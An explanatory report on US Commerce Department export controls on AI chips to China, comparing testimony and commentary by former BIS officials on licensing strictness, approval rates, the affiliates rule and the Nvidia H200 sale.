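# Former US Commerce Department officials on AI chip export controls: their testimony, commentary and disagreements

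## Who the former officials are and how the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for exporting goods with both civilian and military uses, and licenses those exports. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. Several people who used to run the bureau, or parts of it, now advise companies on its rules, hold posts at think tanks and testify to Congress. Four have been especially prominent on chips and China. Kevin Wolf ran the licensing side under President Obama, Nazak Nikakhtar led the bureau for part of the first Trump administration, and Alan Estevez headed it under President Biden. Matthew Borman, a career civil servant, worked there through all three presidencies. They disagree about how strictly BIS should license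 exports to China, whether Nvidia should sell China its H200 chip, and how far American rules should reach into other countries.

### How BIS controls a chip export

Congress made the bureau's powers permanent in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS uses them to maintain the Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive goods, software and technology by technical specification and gives each entry a classification number and a licensing policy. Advanced AI chips are classified under 3A090. Most trade needs no licence. In *Statement of Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar*, her written testimony to a House subcommittee, Nikakhtar (2023) cited BIS figures for 2022 and said that 0.7 percent of American exports to China required one.

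Because the list defines controlled products by specification, a manufacturer can design one that falls just outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes one example. In October 2022 BIS controlled two Nvidia chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, by cutting the chip-to-chip data transfer speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later BIS revised the controls to use a chip's total processing performance and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under them. Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H20.

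Whether a sale needs a licence depends on where the item is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A controlled AI chip needs a licence to go to China whoever the buyer is. Wolf (2023), in *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*, told the same subcommittee that many ordinary commercial items need one only if the seller knows that they are for a military user in China or for weapons of mass destruction. In law, "knows" includes being aware of a high probability, so declining to ask does not exempt a seller. Some sales that would otherwise need a licence qualify for an exception, as many exports to allies do.

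If no exception applies, the company files an application, which BIS reviews with other government agencies. Each rule also sets a review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it, though BIS clarified in October 2023 that they can still consider and approve individual cases. Under case-by-case review, officials start with no presumption either way.

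Federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, allow the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to approve or deny an application in whole or in part, or to return it without action. If BIS intends to deny an application, it notifies the applicant, who has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant can appeal. A return without action is less clear, because it may mean that the application contained a mistake or that the export needed no licence. Nikakhtar told Congress that licensing officers had also used returns to avoid disputes between agencies, and that some applicants then went ahead with the export, reasoning that nobody had refused them.

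According to her testimony, BIS handled 41,446 applications in 2021. It approved 86.0 percent, returned 12.3 percent and denied 1.7 percent. In 2017 it approved 84.6 percent and denied 0.9 percent. These totals cover all destinations and all kinds of items, and military aircraft and related items were the largest category of approvals in both years, so the figures show very little about how BIS treated AI chips bound for China.

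### The Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

Two further tools matter for chips because they are based on the buyer and the technology. The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government judges a security or foreign policy risk, and exports to them need a licence. Cordell Hull, acting head of BIS when it made some of the best-known listings, said in his 2023 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, a congressional advisory body, that the list began in 1997 mostly with front companies and people involved in weapons proliferation. BIS added the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019 and China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, in 2020, and by April 2023 the list held 631 parties based in China. Estevez said in a 2026 interview with The Wire China that the purpose was to deny these companies American technology, not to put them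 out of business.

BIS has traditionally listed each subsidiary separately by name and address, which is a weakness because, as Hull pointed out, a firm can easily change either. Ownership can change too. In November 2020, Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed dealings with American suppliers. The affiliates rule of September 2025 extended listings to companies majority-owned by listed ones.

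The foreign direct product rule addresses another way around the controls, which is to make the chips abroad. An American licence requirement does not by itself stop a factory in Taiwan from selling a Taiwanese-made chip to Huawei. After the 2019 listing, Hull told the commission, suppliers could get round it by moving production offshore. In May and August 2020 BIS therefore issued two rules requiring foreign manufacturers to get an American licence before delivering chips made for Huawei with American design software or manufacturing equipment. The British government cited the change when it reversed its decision to allow Huawei into the country's 5G networks. BIS has since applied versions of the rule to Russia and, from October 2022, to advanced computing in China.

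### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

Wolf told the subcommittee that the October 2022 controls departed from most earlier ones in being unilateral, aimed at one country, and directed at commercial products several steps removed from a weapon. BIS has revised them repeatedly since:

- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputing items and the equipment for making advanced chips, and limited what American citizens and companies could do to help produce them there.
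- October 2023: BIS tightened the technical thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.
- December 2024: BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, widened the foreign direct product rule to cover more chipmaking equipment, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set licensing conditions for advanced chips worldwide.
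- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable AMD chip on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.
- September 2025: BIS issued the affiliates rule.
- January 2026: BIS opened the way for licensed sales of the more powerful H200 to China.
- November 2026: BIS imposed a licence requirement on chips for data centres abroad that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power over a network.

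The AI Diffusion Rule was not formally removed until November 2026, when a new rule deleted most of it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Estevez noted in his interview that the rule was still in the regulations. The Congressional Research Service treats it as rescinded in 2025, which is too early.

### The officials and their present positions

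An under secretary heads BIS, with assistant secretaries below. The president nominates people to these political posts, the Senate confirms them, and they normally leave with the administration. Career officials stay on under presidents of both parties. The titles for officials who fill in when a political post is vacant are easy to confuse. The leadership list of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) has Hull as "acting" under secretary and another official "performing the non-exclusive functions and duties" of an assistant secretary, meaning that this official did the office's delegable work without holding the office. Borman appears on the same list in his regular career post.

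Wolf was Assistant Secretary for Export Administration from 2010 to 2017, a political appointee in charge of export control policy and licensing. He was one of the main drafters of Export Control Reform, the Obama administration's overhaul of defence trade rules, which Nikakhtar later urged Congress to reverse. Akin Gump (2017), a Washington law firm now called Akin, announced his arrival as a partner in January 2017, and he is still there. He was for some years a non-resident fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose biography of him, *Kevin Wolf*, now describes that post in the past tense.

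Nikakhtar started out as a BIS analyst in 2002. From 2018 to 2021 she was Assistant Secretary for Industry and Analysis, a Senate-confirmed post in a different part of the Commerce Department. During 2019 she also performed the duties of the under secretary at BIS, though the Senate did not confirm her to that office. Wiley's *Nazak Nikakhtar* lists her as "Under Secretary for Industry and Security (2019)", but she described the role more exactly in her testimony. She joined the law firm Wiley Rein in February 2021 and was chair of its National Security Practice in July 2026, according to Wiley's *Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar Quoted by Kharon* (2026).

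Estevez is the only one of the four whom the Senate confirmed to run the bureau. It confirmed him on 31 March 2022, and he served until January 2025. Before joining BIS, he spent 36 years at the Defense Department, ending in a senior acquisition and logistics post, and then several years at a private consulting firm, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New BIS Chief Confirmed as Export Control Work Ramps Up*. He is not a lawyer, but he joined Covington, another Washington law firm, as a senior adviser in May 2025 (Covington, 2025). He also sits on CSET's advisory board.

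Borman joined the BIS chief counsel's office in 1992. From 2001 to 2023 he was Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, serving as Wolf's deputy for seven of those years. His last post, which he left in 2025, was Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary for Strategic Trade and Technology Security. He is now a non-resident expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and senior counsel at Akin, as Akin's *Matthew S. Borman* records. Wolf also works at Akin, so agreement between the two should count for somewhat less than agreement between strangers.

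Kevin Kurland spent 28 years at BIS and held its two most senior career positions before joining the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies and CSIS (CSIS, *Kevin Kurland*). Cordell Hull was acting under secretary from November 2019 to December 2020 and is now an executive vice president at Samsung, where he runs policy and government relations for the United States and Canada (National Security Institute, *Cordell Hull*).

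### Clients and independence

In their testimony on 11 May 2023, Wolf and Nikakhtar both said they spoke only for themselves. Wolf named his law firm and his think tank, then said that "the views I express today are my own" and that he was not advocating any change in law or regulation on behalf of anyone else. Nikakhtar said in a footnote that her opinions were hers only and did not represent Wiley Rein or its clients. Hull had made a similar statement the month before.

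Those statements establish in whose name the witnesses spoke, but not who pays them for advice, and their public biographies give only partial information about that. Akin's *Kevin J. Wolf* describes him as advising American semiconductor companies on export rules, including dealings with companies on the Entity List, but names none. Wiley lists semiconductors among the many industries in which Nikakhtar has experience, alongside steel and aquaculture. Akin mentions only "global clients" for Borman. CSET's *Alan Estevez* describes him as advising Covington "as well as other prominent companies", but does not name those companies. None of these biographies indicates whether the person is a registered lobbyist.

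Hull is the only one of the former officials linked to a named chip company. He took a job with Samsung after his 2023 testimony. Samsung makes chips in China, and in September 2025 BIS withdrew an authorisation that had let its facilities there receive certain American items without individual licences. The documents show that Wolf's clients include chip companies and that the other officials' clients may too, but they don't link any of these clients to a particular opinion.

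### Testimony, articles and interviews as evidence

Written testimony is usually the best evidence of what a former official thinks, because the witness chooses and qualifies the words in advance and often footnotes the figures so that others can check them. It only reflects the witness's views at the time, so a statement from May 2023 can show how Wolf or Nikakhtar reasoned about licensing but not what either thought of selling the H200. Answers at a hearing can be blunter and less exact, because the witness has a minute or two to answer a question that a member of Congress has framed, sometimes to get a particular reply.

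Articles are often co-written, which makes it hard to attribute their views to one former official. Borman and eleven co-authors wrote a July 2025 CSIS piece on the Trump administration's AI plan, so only the passages under his name can safely be attributed to him. Estevez co-wrote a Covington client alert on the affiliates rule with thirteen others, *U.S. Department of Commerce Expands End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2025). Client alerts explain what a rule requires, and are poor evidence of whether any one author likes it. In the interview, Estevez said he had considered such a rule in office and decided against it.

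A journalist can press for that sort of answer in an interview, but interviews need to be quoted carefully. The Wire China condensed and edited its conversation with Estevez. In the published version, when asked whether the chip controls had had inadvertent consequences, he replied, "I think we saw these consequences", then immediately denied any correlation between the controls and China's desire for good AI. Quoting only his first sentence would make him seem to concede a point he went on to reject.

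## The May 2023 hearing: how strictly to license exports to China

Wolf and Nikakhtar gave opposing accounts of BIS licensing in testimony to the Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 11 May 2023. The committee also listed Steve Coonen, a former Pentagon adviser on technology exports, and Giovanna Cinelli, a trade lawyer, as witnesses. The subcommittee had not invited BIS, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, a trade newsletter.

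Nikakhtar thought the October 2022 chip controls, then seven months old, were too weak to slow China much. She argued that Chinese firms could reincorporate abroad to avoid the strictest licensing, and that companies on the Entity List could obtain restricted goods through companies not on it. The equipment controls covered only machines for making the most advanced chips, although most chipmaking machines can produce both older and newer chips with minor adjustments.

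In her opening remarks she went further and said that China "no longer needs us" because it could already make leading-edge chips, according to *Biden's China Bans*. That account of the hearing comes from the Coalition for Prosperous America, a group that represents American producers. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of her case, since refusing exports achieves little if the buyer doesn't need them. Estevez said in his 2026 interview that China still could not make comparable chips, partly because the controls had kept it from getting the right equipment.

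### Refusal as the starting point

Nikakhtar wanted BIS to apply a presumption of denial to all applications to export sensitive technology to China, most of which it reviewed case by case. She admitted that her proposal was "very drastic".

Her main argument was that the United States cannot rely on a Chinese buyer's assurances. The Chinese government draws on commercial technology for its armed forces under its policy of military-civil fusion, and she said that the country's national security laws oblige companies to cooperate even when that means breaking American rules. BIS also cannot easily check whether buyers comply with the conditions its licences generally carry, such as not passing the item to another company. American officials visit buyers to check, but she said that in China these visits last only a few hours and the government closely controls them. Yet the ministry that obstructs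 them lets other Commerce Department officials carry out full audits in trade cases. Until BIS had proper access, she wanted it to license no sensitive exports to China, a stricter policy than a presumption of denial.

Coonen complained that BIS approved applications unless it had specific evidence that the buyer would divert the goods, which he said is "extremely difficult to obtain", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears*. If he was right, a presumption of denial would make a lack of information count against exporters, when it had usually worked in their favour.

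Wolf neither endorsed nor opposed a presumption of denial for China in his written statement. He argued that licensing officers apply the policy in the regulations, so people who dislike the results should get the policy changed openly instead of attacking individual decisions. But he accepted part of Nikakhtar's premise. Three months earlier, he had told a Senate committee that the older control system depended on distinguishing civil uses from military ones, and that military-civil fusion made this a serious problem (Wolf 2023, *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls*). His own remedies were common controls with allies and a much larger BIS budget. Nikakhtar thought the licensing staff, whom Wolf used to oversee, were too friendly to business and needed "a complete culture shift".

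They also disagreed about who decides a disputed application. The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments review licence applications together, and a committee of assistant secretaries, chaired by the BIS representative, hears the hardest disputes. Nikakhtar said the chair could override the other departments. Wolf, a former chair, said each department had one vote and could appeal to a cabinet-level board. He said that in the 2021 fiscal year, 568 of 41,446 applications went to the first stage of dispute resolution and only 80 reached the assistant secretaries. His account is more convincing because he described the procedure stage by stage. The low numbers may reflect broad agreement, or officials may not have pursued cases they expected to lose.

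### Wolf and the reforms of 2009–2016

Nikakhtar blamed much of the problem on Export Control Reform, which she dated from about 2009 to 2016. She thought it had loosened the rules and helped technology reach adversaries, directly or through third countries, and that the government should reverse it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2017), President Obama announced the underlying review in August 2009. The review therefore began before Wolf joined BIS, though Microwave Journal called him the reform's "primary strategist" in its introduction to an interview with him.

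Most of the reform concerned military goods. Over seven years, officials reviewed tens of thousands of items, kept the most important on the State Department's munitions list and moved less sensitive ones to Commerce's list. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog, objected that most American arms exports had ended up on a list meant more for civilian goods. It quoted Wolf as saying in 2011 that 30,000 or more generic parts might no longer need controls. Nikakhtar was therefore right that the reform loosened some rules, as officials had intended.

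Wolf gave his fullest defence of the reform five years before the hearing. In *Modernizing Export Controls*, Wolf (2018) told the full committee that the reform had improved national security. He said that allied forces could work together more easily, foreign manufacturers had less reason to avoid American parts, and the rules were more predictable. Officials could also spend less time approving routine sales to allies and more on dangerous buyers. More important for chips, he conceded that the reformers had wanted to review commercial technology as thoroughly as military goods, but that military priorities and a shortage of resources had prevented it.

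Nikakhtar had two priorities for undoing the reform. One was to abolish the "specially designed" test, which can release an item from control depending on what its engineers designed it to do. The other was to tighten the rules on sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the United States. Neither change would have much effect on sales of finished AI chips, because BIS wrote the controls on those chips years after the reform ended and defines the chips mainly by their performance. The first Trump administration left the reform's rules unchanged, as Wolf pointed out to Microwave Journal, and Nikakhtar, who had herself been in charge of BIS, said in 2023 that they were still in force.

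### What a 98 percent approval rate can show

Members and witnesses repeatedly cited BIS's approval of 98 percent of licence applications. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked Nikakhtar whether BIS could really be applying a presumption of denial to companies on the Entity List with an approval rate that high. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported that she said "It's ridiculous" several times as the figure came up.

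The figure is correct only if one leaves out the applications that BIS returned without a decision. Nikakhtar's written statement included the bureau's worldwide totals for five years, from which both versions of the rate can be worked out:

| Year | Approved | Returned | Denied | Approvals as a share of all applications | Approvals as a share of those approved or denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
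| 2017 | 28,891 | 4,949 | 302 | 84.6% | 99.0% |
| 2018 | 30,379 | 4,686 | 281 | 85.9% | 99.1% |
| 2019 | 29,327 | 4,561 | 319 | 85.7% | 98.9% |
| 2020 | 32,687 | 4,754 | 454 | 86.3% | 98.6% |
| 2021 | 35,630 | 5,109 | 707 | 86.0% | 98.1% |

For 2021, leaving out the 5,109 returned applications cuts the total from 41,446 to 36,337 and raises the approval rate from 86 to 98 percent.

Neither rate answers Perry's question, because neither is specific to China, let alone to listed companies. About 15 percent of the 2021 approvals were for military aircraft and related items, which the United States bars companies from selling to China. Coonen's figure was more relevant. She said that BIS approved 91 percent of applications for China in 2022. That still combines AI chips with everything else, and its meaning depends on whether it includes returned applications.

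Wolf replied that approval rates will always be high because companies rarely apply for a licence that they expect BIS to refuse. Applications take time and money, and exporters can read the licensing policy. A company occasionally applies anyway, to prove to a customer that it cannot legally deliver. But he said companies rarely if ever ask to sell China military or satellite equipment, so the refusals they would receive never appear in the figures.

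A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose American companies have 1,000 possible sales to China, and BIS would refuse 400 of them. The companies foresee 388 of those refusals and don't apply, leaving 612 applications. BIS approves 600 and denies 12, an approval rate of 98 percent, although its policy has stopped 40 percent of the possible sales. If BIS would instead refuse only 20 sales, and the companies applied for all 1,000, it would approve 980, and the approval rate would again be 98 percent.

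The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of strictness, because it mostly reflects how well exporters can predict what BIS will do. Wolf's argument shows that critics cannot infer a lax policy from a 98 percent rate, but it doesn't show that the policy was strict, since a lax one could produce the same rate.

A change in the rate can be more informative, because it may mean that BIS has started making decisions that exporters did not expect. Wolf said that if approvals fall below 90 percent and returns increase, the government is probably being stricter than its published policy. He did not specify which approval rate he meant. From 2017 to 2021, approvals were below 90 percent of all applications every year, but never below 98 percent of those either approved or denied. Denials more than doubled over the period while applications rose by about a fifth, which is some evidence of tightening,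 though not specifically towards China.

In 2021, BIS returned seven times as many applications as it denied. Wolf treated a rise in returns as a sign of strictness, while Nikakhtar saw some returns as a way to avoid a decision. Both could be happening, but the published totals don't show how often. Nikakhtar asked BIS to explain its returns in each annual report.

She also wanted the reports to break down licences by exact product classification and to say how many recipients were in countries of concern, and how many of those were state-owned, linked to the military or on the Entity List. She suggested that Congress could receive confidential data from the electronic system in which exporters record their shipments, including those that need no licence. She warned against relying on dollar values, since an exporter might declare controlled software as worth $1 when selling it as part of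 a gaming computer.

Those data would show much more clearly what BIS had approved and for whom, but they would not count the applications that companies never filed. Measuring the full effect of a rule would therefore also require comparing trade before and after it. Wolf told the subcommittee that too many decisions rested on "gut and anecdote and partial data", and he wanted Congress to fund a Commerce Department office to study the effects of controls.

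### The Entity List and companies' affiliates

Nikakhtar wanted BIS to list many more Chinese companies, including every one that supports the military directly or indirectly, and to apply a presumption of denial to them all. She told Perry that 81 percent of about 473 listed Chinese companies faced only case-by-case review, which in her view practically took them off the list. The percentage is approximate at best, because her written statement counted 586 Chinese entities and Hull had counted 631 a month earlier. She also overstated the effect of case-by-case review, which still lets BIS refuse a licence. Suppliers to a listed company need a licence even for ordinary goods that they could sell to most other Chinese buyers without one.

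The subcommittee's chair, Brian Mast, gave stronger evidence that listing did not stop trade. He said that between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved licences worth $60 billion for sales to Huawei and $40 billion for sales to SMIC. A licence only permits a sale, so the companies may have received fewer goods than BIS approved. But unlike the 98 percent rate, these figures are about listed Chinese companies, and they indicate how much trade BIS was willing to allow.

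Even a strict listing does little if the company can buy through a subsidiary. Nikakhtar cited Honor, the former Huawei business, which she accused of helping Huawei evade its listing. In the Commerce Department's unfair trade cases, she said, 25 percent ownership by a foreign government typically counts as control and 5 percent as affiliation. She proposed that BIS use those thresholds to list as many affiliates as it could by name. A general rule would cover companies with less formal connections, such as shared directors, managers or family members. Exporters would have to investigate their customers and, if still unsure, obtain a certificate from the buyer or give up the sale. Companies from allied countries would be exempt.

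BIS adopted a milder version in September 2025. The affiliates rule automatically covered any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed entities, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). A significant minority stake was only a warning sign that exporters had to investigate. As in Nikakhtar's plan, exporters had to check ownership, and they needed a licence if they could not establish who owned the buyer, according to a legal commentary on LexBlog. The Wire China (2025) reported that the rule added more than 20,000 companies to the Entity List. It might still have missed Honor, because it would have covered the company only if its new owners were themselves listed.

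Estevez, who had decided against such a rule in office, told The Wire China there was "some logic to it", but that he preferred the government to do its own research and give companies a clear list of names. Tracing ownership had been difficult even for BIS, which had far more resources than an exporter. He also thought some affiliates of listed companies were harmless, and that cutting them off could damage national security by taking revenue from American and allied firms.

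A list of names is easier for exporters to follow, but Estevez's approach only works if BIS has enough staff to find the affiliates. Nikakhtar said BIS could not identify them all, and Estevez said it had since lost many good people. His worry about harmless affiliates is easier to address, because BIS could license sales to them under a general rule.

The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. On 9 October 2025 China announced new restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers around the world buy from it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said that Washington would suspend the rule for a year "in return for" a suspension of China's restrictions, as Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, reported. China's commerce ministry announced on 30 October that the US would suspend the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Delays 50% Sanctions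 Rule for China’s Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025). The suspension began on 10 November.

A year later BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives no reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the extension as part of the trade truce. At the same time, China suspended its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, following an eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). As of December 2026, exporters do not have to apply the 50 percent test, but they will have to from January unless BIS extends the suspension again or changes the rule.

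Wolf had long argued against this kind of bargain. He told Congress in 2018 that the government should not trade away national security concerns in trade deals. In September 2023, when Republicans criticised the Biden administration for starting a dialogue with China on export enforcement, he said that controls were "non-negotiable and not chits to be traded off", according to Akin's *Kevin Wolf Quoted by World Trade Online on US-China Dialogue* (2023). He added that they were never part of trade talks, but in 2025 they became part of them. In a later television interview, TaiwanPlus' *How Export Controls Became Washington's Favorite National Security Tool*, he explains why the deals with Beijing over rare earths and affiliates were unprecedented. "Unprecedented" is the broadcaster's word and does not itself express disapproval, but Wolf's earlier statements suggest that he disapproved.

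Estevez agrees that export controls should serve national security and not economic policy, but he is less firmly opposed to negotiating over them. He pointed out that governments also trade things they consider essential to their security for a larger agreement in arms control.

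## Whether to sell China the Nvidia H200

By the time the Trump administration suspended the affiliates rule, it had already made chip sales part of its trade talks with China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, the weaker chip designed to fall below the 2023 limits, would need a licence, because officials feared that China would use it in supercomputers. In July it agreed to allow the sales as part of a deal with Beijing. It issued licences only in August, after Nvidia promised the government 15 percent of the revenue, according to *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. ITIF complained that nobody could tell whether the administration wanted leverage in trade talks, money or a lasting American lead in semiconductors.

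More than 20 former national security officials and researchers asked the Commerce Department to stop the H20 sales, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision*. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had called the H20 a "heavily deprecated chip". The US had barred the H100 from China, and the signers answered that the H20 outperformed it at inference, which is running a trained model to produce answers. The newsletter named three signers, none of whom was Wolf, Nikakhtar, Borman or Estevez.

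### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China (Fortune, 2025). He did not include Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming denial. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

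Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter qualifies for case-by-case review only if it certifies, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users;
- the total computing power of that model sent to China will be at most half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States;
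- the buyer is not a military user or on the Entity List, and will keep such parties from using the chips over a network;
- the company has given BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, and a description of the buyer's security;
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment, or a sample of it, in the United States.

The volume limit is based on shipments since the chip first went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s for use in the United States since then, it could send up to 300,000 to China, and every further American sale would raise the limit. Applications that do not meet the conditions face a presumption of denial, as do applications to send the same chips to a Chinese company's data centre in most other countries.

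BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because it thought companies were more likely to apply under case-by-case review. That supports Wolf's explanation of why approval rates stay high.

Trump had said the government would take 25 percent of the H200 sales. It could collect this money because the testing requirement meant that chips made abroad now had to pass through the United States on their way to China. On 14 January he imposed a 25 percent tariff on advanced chips imported for customers outside the United States, as Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. Brian Mast, who had chaired the 2023 hearing, had meanwhile introduced a bill to give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS licensed such chips for China.

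### Few deliveries

In January China's customs service reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials told Chinese companies not to buy them unless necessary. On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By July more Chinese buyers had American licences, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

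The first chips arrived in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, after China began granting import licences case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Borman had said in 2025 that exporters use only about half of the licences that BIS approves. For most of the year, far fewer than half of the H200s that BIS permitted reached China.

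Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its third quarter, then announced on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Hopper includes both the H20 and the H200, so the figure may not be for H200s alone. Nvidia still had American permission to sell the chips when it stopped. The November rule on data centres abroad took effect two days after the announcement.

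### How far the H200 exceeds the earlier limit

Estevez told The Wire China that the H200 is "multiples better than the line that we had drawn". He didn't say how many times better, but readers can calculate that using the regulations.

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can theoretically perform per second. Each step counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on. A chip processes shorter numbers faster, so BIS calculates TPP for each bit length and uses the highest result.

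Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H200 at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that speeds up calculations by skipping some of the zeros, and BIS does not count it. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives a figure of 1,979 without sparsity. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, which is consistent with the 14,000 to 17,500 range of the January tariff that Trump designed to cover the H200.

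The earlier limits appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which Borman signed shortly before he left. A data-centre chip fell into the most restricted category at a TPP of 4,800. A lower category started at 2,400 for chips with enough performance per unit of area, and some smaller, denser chips were controlled from 1,600. According to TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), the H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold.

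| Chip or limit | TPP | H200's TPP as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 6.7 |
| Lower category begins | 2,400 | 6.6 |
| Most restricted category begins | 4,800 | 3.3 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review, January 2026 | 21,000 | 0.75 |

Estevez was right, whichever line he meant. TechInsights put the H200's computing performance at 13 times the H20's, but it used a figure with sparsity for the H200 and one without for the H20, which roughly doubles the ratio.

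TPP measures only arithmetic, but inference often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. That is how the H20 could beat a chip with a much higher TPP. The January rule therefore also capped memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes per second, which is above the H200's 4,800.

### Estevez's case against the sale

Estevez said he would not have allowed the sale. He expects AI to decide much of how armies fight, and he compared access to the best chips to having better radar than the enemy. After leaving office, he and his colleagues met at Stanford to review their work on AI and concluded that one of the greatest risks was that Trump would loosen the controls.

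He does not want the controls to last forever. He expects China to spend heavily on getting around them and sometimes to succeed, so he sees them as a delay that helps only if American technology keeps improving. Once China can make an equivalent product, he sees no point in refusing to sell it. He did not say how many China would have to be able to make, though a country that could produce a few thousand H200 equivalents a year would still gain a great deal from buying 100,000.

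Estevez also described a checklist his team used before imposing a major control. Officials asked what they wanted to achieve, whether the control was likely to achieve it, whether they could enforce it, what it would cost industry, whether they needed allies, and how the adversary was likely to retaliate.

He did not apply the list to the H200, but it is useful for judging the decision. BIS can enforce a refusal more easily than the January conditions, which depend partly on what Chinese buyers report about their own customers. Nikakhtar had told Congress in 2023 that the US could not rely on such assurances. A refusal costs the industry revenue, though Beijing's reluctance to admit the chips limited the loss. The US needs little help from allies to stop an American company's sale. On retaliation, Estevez thought China had imposed its rare earth controls in response to tariffs, not chip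 controls. Most of the answers favour keeping the restriction, but the first two questions are the hardest to settle because they depend on how much the extra chips would help China's armed forces.

### Borman on calibration

Borman made his main statements on the subject in the summer of 2025, before the H200 announcement. In a CSIS podcast that June, he said the controls had kept Chinese factories from producing the most advanced chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. He was more cautious about adding controls. Imposing one is "relatively easy", he said, but it is much harder to foresee the retaliation and the effects on American companies, and then to track them as they happen. BIS also has to make sure that a foreign competitor will not take the sale.

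He used AI chips as an example of the difficulty. To him, the existing policy seemed intended to stop China from training large language models. If other uses of AI also threaten security, BIS might need to restrict more chips, and would then have to consider whether American companies could find enough customers outside China.

In August Borman took part in *Back & Forth 5*, a written debate published by CSIS. Marco Macchiavelli, a finance professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argued that export controls hurt the companies they are supposed to protect. Borman and Navin Girishankar, who runs CSIS's economic security department, replied that BIS should concentrate on the technologies that matter most for security and measure the results. They also found it "worrying" that the administration had reversed chip restrictions in return for rare earths and was reportedly granting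 licences for a share of revenue.

That is a criticism of how the administration made the H20 deal, and it doesn't show whether Borman would have licensed the H200 without a payment. Wolf's and Nikakhtar's views are even less clear. Nikakhtar appears to have made no public statement on the H20 or the H200, and Wolf appears to have made none on the H20 or the revenue share. In his interview with TaiwanPlus, Wolf explains how BIS sets chip thresholds and how Nvidia lawfully designed products around them, but the broadcaster's description of the interview includes no opinion from him on selling the H200.

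### Whether the controls have slowed China

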